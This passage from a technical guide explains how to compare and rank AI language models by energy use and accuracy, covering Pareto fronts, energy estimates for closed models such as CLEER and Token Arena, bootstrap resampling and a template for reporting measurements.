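When Max is in the test, its 25 Wh stretches the energy scale so far that Large's 5 Wh looks close to Mini's 0.1 Wh. Without Max, Large uses the most energy and scores 0 on energy. Small then wins, although neither Small nor Large has changed.

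In *Smart but Costly?*, Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) point out another problem: an ordinary average doesn't penalise a model for being terrible on one measure. Mini and Max both get 0.50 in the first column because each is best on one measure and worst on the other. A harmonic mean would give both zero, which the researchers consider too harsh.

The study proposes two alternatives and uses them to rate 22 code-writing models from one to five. The first plots each model on a chart with a and e as its axes and measures its distance from the ideal corner, where both are 1. Models within the first fifth of the greatest possible distance get five points, those in the next fifth get four, and so on. The second fits a curve to all the models to estimate the accuracy expected at each level of energy use, then bases each model's rating on its actual accuracy divided by its expected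 accuracy.

Mehditabar and colleagues describe the distance rating as robust to outliers, but it uses the same scale as the weighted sum and has the same weakness. In the invented example, Large gets five points when Max is in the test and two when it isn't. The curve doesn't assume that energy and accuracy rise in proportion, but it also depends on the other models. A weak model can get a good rating if the other low-energy models are just as weak. As with the AI Energy Score's stars, ratings from different tests are therefore not comparable under either method.

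Fixing the scale in advance avoids this. A buyer could decide, for example, that one percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.2 Wh per answer. A weighted sum on that scale ranks models in the same order as the error-cost formula with L = 20 Wh. The buyer might as well use that formula, because the cost of an error is easier to discuss than an abstract weight.

### Score–energy fronts

A Pareto front requires no weights. Of the five models, Mini, Small, Large and Max are on the front, and Medium is off it because Small is more accurate and uses less energy. The front removes the models that no buyer should choose if energy and accuracy are all that matter, but unlike the other rules, it doesn't pick a winner.

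Mehditabar and colleagues rightly object that a front does not rank its members, which can differ greatly in quality. The model that uses the least energy is always on the front, however poor its answers are, unless another model ties with it. Mini is on the front for this reason. The front is best used as a first step, before applying a minimum accuracy or an error cost to choose among the remaining models.

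Setting a minimum accuracy and minimizing expected cost can lead to different choices. Suppose a sixth model uses 4 Wh and gets 75% right. It is on the front, and a buyer who requires at least 75% accuracy would choose it. But it never has the lowest expected cost, because Small has a lower one when L is at most 20 Wh and Large has a lower one when L is at least 20 Wh.

#### How far real models are from the front

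Yang and Armour drew a front for each of their three hardware groups, using the average score on seven benchmarks. Of the 82 configurations, 21 were on a front. For each of the other 61, another configuration on the same hardware scored at least as well with less energy. Depending on the group, the median configuration off the front used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the lowest-energy configuration in its group that scored at least as well.

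The largest difference was on the RTX PRO 6000. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on scored 77.6 and typically used 1,307 Wh to run a whole benchmark. Gemma-4-26B-A4B with reasoning off scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh, about one twenty-seventh as much energy.

Reasoning mode explains part of that gap, since it usually multiplies energy use. Only 6 of the 42 configurations with reasoning on were on a front, though those 6 included the highest scorer in each group. A buyer who needs the last few points of accuracy may still want reasoning, but most of these configurations used a lot of energy to get a score that another model reached with less.

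The output budget affects which models are on the front. Some reasoning models ran out of tokens before finishing, so Yang and Armour redrew the fronts with their optimistic correction for truncated answers. This added several more reasoning configurations, with scores between 78 and 90, but removed none of the configurations with reasoning off. The low-energy end of the fronts is therefore better established than the high-accuracy end.

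Newer models may not be on the front either. Yang and Armour found no clear trend over time in energy per point of benchmark score. The best figure improved by a factor of 5 to 32 compared with the oldest models in each group, but many new models were much less efficient than the best. Their sample contains few models from before mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about long-term progress. It gives buyers a better reason to measure a new model before assuming it is more efficient.

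### The case for a score based on energy alone

Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* deliberately excludes accuracy, and its developers encourage users to check accuracy separately. They chose star ratings because people already know how to read them. A purchasing department can write a star rating into a contract without understanding seven benchmarks.

There is a good argument for keeping energy separate from accuracy and letting buyers choose how to combine them. A hospital and a games company need different kinds of accuracy, so any combined score would suit at most one of them. Four of the five invented models can come first, depending on the rule used. An energy measurement also stays useful when a benchmark goes out of date.

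Looking up accuracy separately works only if the accuracy and energy figures describe the same serving configuration. Suppose a buyer sees Phi-4-reasoning-plus's five-star energy rating for ordinary text generation, then finds a mathematics score that the developer measured with reasoning on. The buyer would be combining the energy use of one configuration with the accuracy of another that uses over 500 times as much energy.

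A single label can also lead buyers to a poor choice, so they need both energy and accuracy figures. Choosing the text generator with the lowest energy use would mean choosing distilgpt2, regardless of its accuracy. An accuracy leaderboard doesn't show that Granite with reasoning on uses 27 times as much energy as a Gemma model with a higher score.

The evidence therefore supports reporting energy and accuracy as separate numbers, measured in the same run and published together. A label could still be simple. It could award stars only to models that reach a minimum accuracy for the task, and print the accuracy beside the watt-hours. Energy alone is enough for a buyer who has tested several models and would be equally happy with answers from any of them.

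## Comparing models whose weights and hardware are not public

A buyer can test a closed model's accuracy by sending it questions, and the provider's bill shows how many tokens it used. Only the provider can measure the energy, because the model runs on the provider's machines, which also handle many other requests. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models are therefore missing from rankings based on measured energy.

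Developers have published little that would help compare these models. OpenAI's 0.34 Wh per ChatGPT query and Google's 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt each describe a whole service rather than a single model, and Mistral has published only lifecycle emissions for a short chat. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found that developers had become less open about environmental impact.

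### The AI Energy Score's route for closed models

Developers of closed models can run the AI Energy Score's test on their own H100s and upload the logs. A script checks the type of GPU, and the project publishes only the energy results.

Developers who submit logs through AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal* attest that the logs are accurate and unaltered, and that the run reflects the model they use in production, including any compression. The project relies on this attestation, so an outsider couldn't tell if a company had tested a smaller model than the one it sells.

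Only Salesforce, which helped create the score, seems to have used this route. It announced at the launch that it would be the first to disclose figures for its proprietary models. Two months later, Hugging Face complained in *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* (2025) that closed-model providers had yet to submit the models they run in production. At the time, 15 of the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, were closed. The Heatmap article suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still hadn't taken part by September 2026.

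Even if they did, the results would be for requests processed one at a time with Hugging Face's own software libraries. Google would also have to move Gemini from its own TPU chips to NVIDIA's. The ranking might not match the energy use of these companies' busy servers, but it would at least be based on measurements.

### Estimating from model size

EcoLogits, an open-source software library, estimates energy use from the number of tokens, the model's total and active parameters, and an assumption about the hardware a model of that size needs. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so EcoLogits uses rumoured parameter counts for them, according to Hugging Face. If a rumoured count is too high, the model ranks as less efficient than it is.

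An estimate for GPT-4o shows how much the assumed size matters. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* put the model's total at 100 to 400 billion parameters. It took the highest value and assumed that a quarter of the parameters were active, which gives 100 billion. Each active parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes

2 × 100 billion × 500 = 100 trillion operations

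Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o uses about 0.3 Wh per query. If the model had 100 billion parameters in total and the same share of them were active, the estimate would be about 0.08 Wh. A rival model that used 0.2 Wh would rank ahead of GPT-4o under the first estimate and behind it under the second.

Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026), in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, applied EcoLogits only to 16 open-weight models, because they had no reliable sizes for closed ones. They took token counts from the Vals Index, a set of 2,157 long agent tasks in fields such as finance, coding, healthcare and law. Dividing their totals by the number of tasks gives these approximate values:

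| Model | Energy for the full index | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 23.8 kWh | 11 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 140 kWh | 65 Wh |
| GLM-5.2 | 328 kWh | 152 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 869 kWh | 403 Wh |
| Kimi K3 | 1,700 kWh | 790 Wh |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1,800 kWh | 830 Wh |

Kimi K3 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models, at 57%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about four points lower and used a twelfth of the energy. A fairly large error in the assumed hardware would not change which of these two used less energy, but it could change the order of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max, whose energy use differed by only 6%.

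Energy estimates can be wrong even when a model's size is known. Fowler and colleagues count only the energy of output tokens, which under one set of assumptions was about 11% of the total for the typical coding-agent call described earlier. The true totals could therefore be several times higher, and a model that repeatedly processes long texts between short outputs would appear more efficient than it is.

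### Estimating from speed and hardware

Another method starts from the power of the hardware:

energy per token = power / tokens per second

*Energy Use of AI Inference* estimates the energy use of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on busy, well-run servers. Its figure of 0.31 Wh comes from three open models with more than 200 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. The figure is a reasonable guide to the typical energy use of a large model, but it can't be used to rank closed models because it is the same for all of them.

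It also assumes that the closed models resemble these three in size and serving. The same study estimates that better model design could cut energy use by a factor of 1.5 to 10, and better serving by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Outsiders can't see which of these improvements a company already uses, so two closed models that look alike could differ severalfold in energy use.

Researchers can estimate and compare the energy use of closed models by timing their answers over the internet and assuming what hardware they run on. But the calculation requires the total number of tokens the hardware generates per second across all users, and a user can see only the speed of their own answer.

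Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites benchmark results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system with many GPUs. With five requests in progress, each user received about 161 tokens per second and the system generated 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, each user received 32 tokens per second, but the total was 61 times higher, at 48,929. In Yang and Armour's tests, power varied by much less than a factor of 61, so the slower answers probably used far less energy per token.

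#### How one assumption reverses two models

Suppose an outsider times two invented closed models. G writes 80 tokens per second for each user and H writes 40. The outsider assumes that each GPU accounts for 1,000 watts, including its share of the server and cooling. The estimate is

energy per token = (number of GPUs × 1,000) / (speed per user × requests in progress)

With eight GPUs and 50 requests, G uses 8,000 / (80 × 50) = 2 joules per token. Other plausible assumptions change the order:

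| Assumption | Model G | Model H | Lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use 8 GPUs and serve 50 requests | 2 J | 4 J | G |
| Same, but H serves 200 requests | 2 J | 1 J | H |
| Same as the first row, but G uses 24 GPUs | 6 J | 4 J | H |

The user would see the same two speeds in every row. A GPU draws somewhat more power with 200 requests than with 50, but the increase is far smaller than the fourfold one needed to cancel the saving.

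The cases in the second and third rows are quite likely in practice. Large batches slow down each user's answer, and spreading a model over more GPUs speeds the answer up. If an estimator assumes the same batch size and number of GPUs for every model, fast services will tend to look more efficient than they are.

### Token Arena

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, use the speed-and-hardware method on live services. They monitor 78 endpoints, where an endpoint is one version of a model at one provider. For each, they calculate

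joules per token = rated power × utilisation × PUE / tokens per second

joules per correct answer = joules per token × tokens per answer / accuracy

One study measures speed, answer length and accuracy directly. Rated power depends on the type of chip, and the study assumes 70% utilisation when the provider hasn't disclosed a figure. Its list includes closed models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but it reports energy figures only for the open model gpt-oss-120B. These range from 6.2 to 38.4 joules per correct answer across the model's 19 endpoints.

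The ranking depends mainly on how many requests share the hardware. Gao and colleagues work through an example for Cerebras, a company whose chips are each the size of a whole silicon wafer:

23,000 W × 0.70 × 1.20 / 2,988 tokens per second = 6.5 joules per token

That calculation charges one user for the whole wafer. The result is then reduced to 0.18 joules because other requests share the wafer. This implies about 36 requests, but the source of that number is not explained. If the true number were 18, Cerebras's energy per token would double, and Cerebras could rank below other providers.

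The headline figure of 6.2 joules per correct answer is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 0.18 joules per token for the same endpoint. At 2,900 tokens per answer and 78% accuracy, that estimate gives 670 joules per correct answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to a "batch-size adjustment", but the 0.18 joules already accounts for requests sharing hardware. At that rate, 6.2 joules per correct answer would allow only about 27 tokens per attempt.

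Measurements also suggest the headline figures are much too low. Yang and Armour measured 1.5 Wh, or 5,400 joules, for each correct AIME answer from gpt-oss-120b on one workstation card. AIME problems are harder than Token Arena's mix of questions, but probably not hundreds of times harder, so the 670-joule figure is more plausible.

The energy ranking by Gao and colleagues is not reliable until they explain two adjustments in their own example. One changes the result by a factor of 36, and the next by a factor of 108. Both factors are larger than the 6.2-fold gap between the best and worst endpoints, which Gao and colleagues argue exceeds any plausible error in their energy model.

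Their accuracy measurements don't have this problem. The same model, gpt-oss-120B, scored between 41.5% and 51.0% on AIME 2025, depending on the endpoint, so buyers should test accuracy at the endpoint they plan to use.

### CLEER

The most developed estimates for closed models come from CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released it on September 29, 2026. Its four steps are called testing, mapping, projection and distribution:

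1. The team measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware. It varied the batch size, the server settings and how the GPUs shared the work, in more than 2,400 test runs.
2. It matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance.
3. It used the power curves measured for those open models to estimate the closed model's energy per token.
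4. It expressed the result as a range, calibrated against the few figures that providers have disclosed.

CLEER's energy figures come from real tests under a variety of conditions, which makes it better than assuming a parameter count and a batch size. But its ranking depends on the assumption that two models with similar performance use similar amounts of energy, which can be wrong. If a company speeds up a large model by spreading it over extra GPUs, CLEER may match it to a smaller open model and underestimate its energy use. CLEER may also overestimate the energy use of a model run in very large batches on efficient chips, because its slower answers can resemble those of a less efficient model.

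#### Gemini needs a separate method

Outsiders have no tool for measuring energy on Google's TPUs, so Sustainable AI Group couldn't build a comparable set of open models for Gemini. Instead, it started from the accelerator energy that Google published and adjusted that figure using Gemini's observed performance, the published power of TPUs and assumptions about how Google runs the models. It then varied the uncertain inputs at random many times to get a range of estimates.

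An error in Google's starting figure, or in how CLEER adjusts it, would raise or lower the estimates for all the Gemini models together, so the order within the Gemini family is more reliable than a comparison between Gemini and Claude or GPT.

Assumptions about data centres may add to this error. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses a default PUE of 1.45, the US average, which users can change. Google reports 1.09, so leaving the default in place would overstate Gemini's energy by a third compared with a model whose data centre has a PUE of 1.45.

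#### The same number of tokens for every model

The dashboard shows energy for chat and agent sessions of three sizes, based on public records of real use. Every model gets the same number of tokens, so the dashboard essentially ranks models by energy per token. The ranking doesn't account for how much each model writes, how long it reasons, how its tokenizer splits the text or how many steps it takes to finish a task.

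Sustainable AI Group acknowledges that actual results depend on how many tokens a model generates. Closed providers report token counts, so a buyer can correct for much of this. The buyer can run the same tasks on each model, record the billed tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and multiply the number of each kind of token by CLEER's estimate for that kind. This also counts the energy of failed attempts, which the equal workload leaves out.

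### Where the estimates agree and disagree

Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary chat answer uses 0.3 Wh, *Energy Use of AI Inference* estimates 0.31 Wh, and OpenAI's chief executive puts it at 0.34 Wh. The first two estimates are close only because they assume different answer lengths. Epoch AI assumed 500 output tokens and *Energy Use of AI Inference* assumed 300, so their estimates per token are 2.2 and 3.7 joules, which differ by a factor of 1.7.

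Estimates of the energy gap between models differ. Sustainable AI Group found that the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task by a factor of more than 30. In the Vals report, the highest energy total is about 76 times the lowest, even though the report covers only open models. Some of the difference between the estimates probably comes from token counts, because Fowler and colleagues used each model's own count. The two studies also covered different models.

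Estimates differ most for agent sessions. In CLEER, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one uses more than 100 times as much. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates 600 Wh for its author's median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is 2,500 times Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt. Couch (2026) also expects a Claude Code session to use orders of magnitude more energy than a median query, in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*.

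These results don't directly contradict each other, because a chat session can include many prompts and one writer's coding habits may be unusual. The 600 Wh estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from 250 to 1,200 Wh depending on the energy assumed for rereading stored tokens, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Two energy estimates for Kimi K3 may be compatible. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) estimates that a typical request emits 3.2 grams of CO2 on the Texas grid. Token Arena lists roughly 400 grams per kWh for Texas, so such a request would use about 8 Wh. A task in the Vals report takes about 790 Wh, so the two estimates would agree if the agent made around 100 such requests per task.

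Estimating energy from price gives different results again. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, estimated Kimi K3's energy from a server with eight GPUs rated at 1.4 kW each, plus 1.5 kW for the other components. He then assumed that other models use energy in proportion to their price. Fowler and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about a sixth as much per task as Kimi K3, but they list the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro as using about half as much energy as Kimi K3. If their estimate is right, Wickham's assumption would put DeepSeek's energy at about a third of the correct figure.

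In CLEER, the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons. Price is therefore a better guide than chance, although these comparisons use estimated rather than measured energy.

### How far to trust the order

These estimates can distinguish a short chat answer from a long coding session, or a very large model from a very small one, but they can't reliably rank similar models from different companies. In the examples above, a single unknown, such as the model's size, the batch size or the energy of rereading, could change a result by a factor of four or five. It would be sensible to treat two companies' models as tied if their estimates differ by less than that.

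Comparisons within one company are somewhat safer because the company probably runs its models on similar hardware, which cancels out some of the errors. CLEER's estimates for larger models such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol average nearly four times those for lightweight ones such as Haiku and Terra. The buyer should still repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible inputs for each model and accept the order only if it stays the same every time.

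### What developers would need to publish

A few measured numbers would remove most of the guesswork. For each model and reasoning mode, a developer could publish:

- the average energy per new input token, per reread token and per output token over a stated period;
- the equipment it counted, including idle machines and cooling;
- the type of chip and the average number of requests running at once.

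Buyers could use the first two to calculate from their bills how much energy their own work uses. The third would help outsiders check whether the numbers are plausible.

Google must already have something close to this, because it calculated each model's average energy per prompt to find its median prompt. Other companies may worry that competitors could infer a model's size or running costs from its energy per token. Berget AI, which hosts open models, already shows customers the estimated emissions of each request. Sustainable AI Group says that if a developer publishes trustworthy measurements for a model, those measurements can directly replace the CLEER estimate. Its chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap News that he hopes providers who think the estimates are wrong will prove it with data.

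## Testing, reporting and using a ranking

Measured rankings are more reliable than estimates for closed models, but two models can still swap places when a tester repeats the run or picks other questions. Few leaderboards show how easily that could happen. The AI Energy Score, for example, gives one average per model and no range.

### Repeating the runs

When Yang and Armour reran a benchmark with the same configuration, its energy use typically changed by 7%. Some of that variation comes from the meter, and some comes from the model, whose random sampling produces answers of different lengths each time.

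If 7% is the standard deviation of one run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 7% × √2, or about 10%. Two models measured once each would have to differ by nearly 20% for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With ten runs of each model, a difference of about 6% would be enough.

Repeating a measurement doesn't remove an error that is the same in every run. Because of their sensors, energy readings from two GPUs of the same type can differ by 10% for identical work, so all the models should run on the same card. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter warned in March 2026 that GPU energy is hard to measure accurately when the work is short or trials follow one another without a break. The order of the runs can matter too, because a chip still hot from the last run leaks more current, which could raise the measured energy of whichever model runs second. Running the models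 in the order A, B, B, A spreads that effect between them.

The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists an image classifier called swinv2-large-patch4-window12-192-22k twice, apparently by accident, at 1.29 and 1.39 Wh per 1,000 queries. If both rows are for the same model, two averages of ten runs each differed by 8%. An object detector also appears twice, with almost identical figures of 3.28 and 3.29 Wh. Differences of a few per cent on this leaderboard are probably not worth acting on.

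Electricity for repeat runs is cheap, and access to the GPUs is the bigger expense. All of Yang and Armour's experiments together used about 1.34 MWh of GPU energy, which would cost $268 at their price of $0.20 per kWh.

### Resampling the questions

A test set is only a sample of the questions a model could face, and a different sample might produce a different order. Testers can estimate how much this matters without collecting new questions, by using a method called the bootstrap:

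1. From a test of 1,000 questions, draw 1,000 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every model's energy and accuracy on that draw, using the same drawn questions for all models.
3. Rank the models.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range of ranks that covers the middle 95% of draws for each model.

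*TraceDance* (2026), which tests how language models behave as agents, resampled its 107 benchmarks 5,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the draws, the next four models had ranks between 2 and 5, and the last four had ranks between 6 and 9. Numbering those nine models from 1 to 9 suggests far more precision than the data support.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code evaluation, had enough data to distinguish only 3 of 15 pairs of neighbouring models in its ranking. The top-ranked model had a 57% chance of finishing first.

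Two models can differ in performance even when their error ranges overlap. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses such overlaps to describe how well its tests separate neighbouring models, which is cautious but can miss real differences. In the *TraceDance* results, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate has a range of 28.7% to 38.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's has a range of 24.8% to 34.0%, but the range for the difference between them is 1.7 to 6.6 points, which excludes zero. This range is narrower because both models faced the same tasks, so a sample of harder tasks would lower both scores and leave the gap much the same.

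Testers also need to resample whole problems rather than individual results. Results from the same problem tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the ranking look more certain than it is. *PerfArena* (2026) ranks language models by the energy that their programs use, not the energy used to run the models, but the same statistics apply. It found that 52 of 78 pairs of models differed in energy when it resampled individual results, but only 39 did when it resampled whole problems. For an agent that makes 50 model calls per task, testers need to resample whole tasks.

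#### Yang and Armour's check

Yang and Armour tested their score–energy fronts with 2,000 draws. In each draw, they resampled the questions and attempts behind the scores and randomly varied each benchmark's energy by the 7% they had seen between runs. The overall score had a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Of the 21 configurations on the fronts, 18 stayed there in at least 85% of draws. The other three have very close rivals:

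| Configuration, all with reasoning off | Draws in which it stayed on the front | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77% | Within 0.1 points on score |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 65% | Within 2% on energy |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 49% | Within 2% on energy |

Each configuration that was not on a front joined one in at most 40% of draws. A buyer can therefore trust most of the shortlist but has no good reason to prefer GLM-4.5-Air to its neighbour.

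They also left out one benchmark at a time. The energy ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.986), but only 16 of the 21 configurations stayed on a front no matter which benchmark was left out. The fronts depend more on the choice of tasks than the energy ranking does, because accuracy on one benchmark can determine whether a model is on the front. If a model leads only when a particular task is included, the buyer should check whether their work resembles that task.

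These checks test how chance and the choice of benchmark affect the ranking, but they can't reveal a mistake that affects every draw, such as an output limit that is too low or an unsuitable server setting.

### Combining several tasks

A ranking over several tasks needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can change the winner. Suppose two invented models take these amounts of energy per request:

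| | Chat | Mathematics | Sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 1 Wh | 40 Wh | 41 Wh | 6.3 Wh |
| Model K | 2 Wh | 30 Wh | 32 Wh | 7.7 Wh |

K has the lower sum because it uses 10 Wh less than J on mathematics and only 1 Wh more on chat. J has the lower geometric mean because that method compares ratios. K uses twice as much energy as J on chat, while J uses only 1.33 times as much as K on mathematics.

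The geometric mean suits a general ranking. It also keeps the models in the same order if the tester doubles the number of mathematics problems, because every model's mathematics total roughly doubles. A sum would give mathematics twice the weight.

But a buyer who knows the mix of requests should use a weighted sum instead of a geometric mean, because electricity bills depend on total energy use. In this example, J uses less energy if there are more than ten chat requests for every mathematics problem.

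In Yang and Armour's data, the choice made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.985 to 0.995), even though programming was the largest part of the sum for 93 of the 134 configurations. Models that used a lot of energy on one benchmark mostly used a lot on the others too. With only two or three tasks, or with models that specialise, calculating both would be safer.

### Judging a published ranking

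Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025) is a good ranking to practise on because it includes the full results table, and other groups have since measured one of the models it ranks. It came out two days after OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. It compares seven models on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, using 100 prompts and three output lengths. The first three columns of figures are the published watt-hours per query, and the last two are the differences between them.

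| Model | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | Extra for the next 25 | Extra for the last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.49 | 0.98 | 2.02 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.84 | 3.83 | 8.31 | 1.99 | 4.48 |
| Phi-4 | 4.03 | 6.79 | 7.93 | 2.76 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.91 | 7.38 | 9.68 | 2.47 | 2.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.30 | 8.67 | 10.46 | 3.37 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.15 | 10.48 | 17.37 | 2.33 | 6.89 |
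| Command A | 8.95 | 10.18 | 18.96 | 1.23 | 8.78 |

#### Checking the table against itself

Hugging Face concludes that the two gpt-oss models are the most efficient of the seven. That holds for gpt-oss-20b at every length, by a factor of nearly four, but not for gpt-oss-120b, which used more energy than Phi-4 at 100 tokens. Qwen3 and Command A also change places, with Command A using slightly less energy at 50 tokens and more at the other two lengths.

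The last two columns suggest why the order is unstable. When a GPU handles one request at a time, each extra token should take roughly the same energy, so 50 extra tokens should take about twice as much as 25. Only the gpt-oss models come close. Phi-4, Llama and Gemma might have stopped before reaching 100 tokens, if that setting was a maximum. Stopping early can't explain the result for Command A, whose last 50 tokens took seven times as much energy as the 25 before them. The table doesn't include repeated runs, so a reader can't tell how much of this is random variation.

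Hugging Face's explanation for gpt-oss's low energy figures, which partly credits its mixture-of-experts design, is also incomplete. Qwen3 30B is a mixture of experts too, and it used 8.6 times as much energy as gpt-oss-20b for 100 tokens, despite having fewer active parameters (about 3 billion compared with 3.6 billion). Something other than the number of active parameters must be responsible, and the software that runs the experts is a likely cause.

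#### Comparing it with other measurements

gpt-oss-120b used 1.84 Wh for 25 tokens, which is 6,624 joules, or about 265 joules per token. The prompt accounts for little of that, since the later tokens took even more energy each.

The vendor haimaker.ai tested the same model on two A100s, in *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025). With one request at a time, it reports 0.63 kWh per million tokens, or 2.3 joules per token. (If the million includes prompt tokens, the figure is about 3 joules per output token.) With 128 requests at once and longer answers, it reports 0.09 kWh, or 0.32 joules per token. This is a company's own test, so it is weaker evidence than a study with a full method, but it makes it possible to split the gap:

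| Test of gpt-oss-120b | Joules per token | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, eight A100s, apparently one request at a time | 265 | – |
| haimaker.ai, two A100s, one request at a time | 2.3 | 117-fold |
| haimaker.ai, two A100s, 128 requests at a time | 0.32 | 7-fold |

Batch size is the usual explanation for a gap like this, and here it accounts for a factor of about seven. Its effect can be larger, as in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), where raising it from one request to 64 on a single H100 cut energy per token 43- to 47-fold. But most of the gap for gpt-oss-120b is between two tests that seem to have run one request at a time on the same type of GPU.

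Idle GPUs explain some of the difference, since eight draw about four times as much idle power as two. Slow software probably explains more. Eight A100s draw at most about 3,200 watts. If the figure of 265 joules per token covers only the GPUs, they produced no more than 12 tokens per second, compared with 97 for the vendor's two A100s.

Hugging Face's other results also show the very high figures appearing when one of these tests spreads a model over several GPUs. The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists Phi-4 at 0.029 Wh per query, which is about 10 joules per token if each answer was 10 tokens long. In the August test it used 580 joules per token, or 56 times as much. Llama 3 70B used about 620 joules per token on the leaderboard, and the Llama of the same size in the August test used 707. Phi-4 ran on a single GPU for the leaderboard, while Llama needed several. The vendor's result suggests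 that better software can avoid most of the extra energy use.

The two large studies measured gpt-oss-120b on busy servers. In their text, Chung, Wu and colleagues give only relative savings for this model, not joules per token. Yang and Armour report 1.5 Wh (5,400 joules) per correct AIME answer rather than per token. At 265 joules per token, 5,400 joules would be enough for only about 20 tokens, far too few to solve a competition problem. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, each token took about half a joule, close to the vendor's figure for a busy server.

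Microsoft's researchers found in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that widely quoted estimates and measurements made under unrealistic conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. The August figure for gpt-oss-120b appears to be several hundred times too high for a busy service.

#### What a buyer can still use

An error that affected every model equally would leave the order intact, but this one probably didn't. Qwen3 30B used 1.8 times as much energy as the dense Llama 3.1 70B at 100 tokens. But on the well-run servers that Chung, Wu and colleagues tested, Qwen3 30B A3B used far less energy per token than a dense model of about the same size. Its place near the bottom of the August table is therefore probably wrong for a busy service.

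The result for gpt-oss-20b is more believable because its lead was large and consistent. On the AI Energy Score's reasoning list, it also uses less energy than gpt-oss-120b at each level of reasoning effort, although the gap narrows. The larger model uses 4.7 times as much energy at low effort and 1.5 times as much at high effort. The order can reverse when the effort levels differ, since gpt-oss-20b uses 5.5 Wh per query at high effort and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.3 Wh at low effort.

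A buyer shouldn't compare those figures with Phi-4's 0.029 Wh, which comes from the separate list of very short answers. Phi-4 would appear more than 180 times as efficient as gpt-oss-120b, mostly because it wrote far fewer tokens.

### A one-page report

Most of the investigation above would have been unnecessary if the tester had filled in a one-page form. The right-hand column shows how much of the form's information the August article provides.

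| Item | What to write | In the August 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact name, release, number format and reasoning mode | Family and size only |
| Boundary | GPU, server or data centre; whether idle power is included | Not stated |
| Meter | Sensor or software, its version and how often it takes readings | CodeCarbon, no version |
| Hardware | GPU type, number, memory and power limit | Eight A100s |
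| Server settings | Program and version, batch limit, requests actually running, delay, caching | Not stated |
| Workload | Source of the prompts, how many, their length and language | 100 prompts from a named collection |
| Output budget | Maximum and average tokens written, share of answers cut off | 25, 50 and 100 tokens |
| Accuracy | Score on the same answers, and how the tester marked them | None |
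| Result and uncertainty | Energy per token and per completed task, number of runs, range of ranks | Energy per query, no range |
| Date | Day of the test, and of any correction | Date of publication |

The test details can be reported briefly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* gives much of this information in a few notes under its energy table: version 0.23 of vLLM, one H100, 100 questions from the mathematics set GSM8K, 50 power readings a second and output tokens as the divisor. It also states that the figures include an idle draw of about 69 watts, which another tester might have subtracted.

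Reports should give energy per token and per request because the two can move in opposite directions. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* found that longer answers can lower the energy per token, by spreading fixed energy over more tokens, while raising the energy per request. The public ML.ENERGY dataset covers much of the template, recording the GPU, the number of GPUs, the batch limit, the average power and whether each run was stable. But its example code for finding the "minimum-energy model" on a science test selects for the lowest energy per token, which leaves out answer length.

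Leaving an unknown value blank is better than guessing. InferenceX, a serving benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, leaves out measured energy when the readings are invalid or when it is unclear which equipment they cover, according to the firm's *Energy per token*.

The date matters because published results can change. The average for reasoning in the article by Metz and Bass, for example, changed from one day to the next.

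### Energy clauses in contracts

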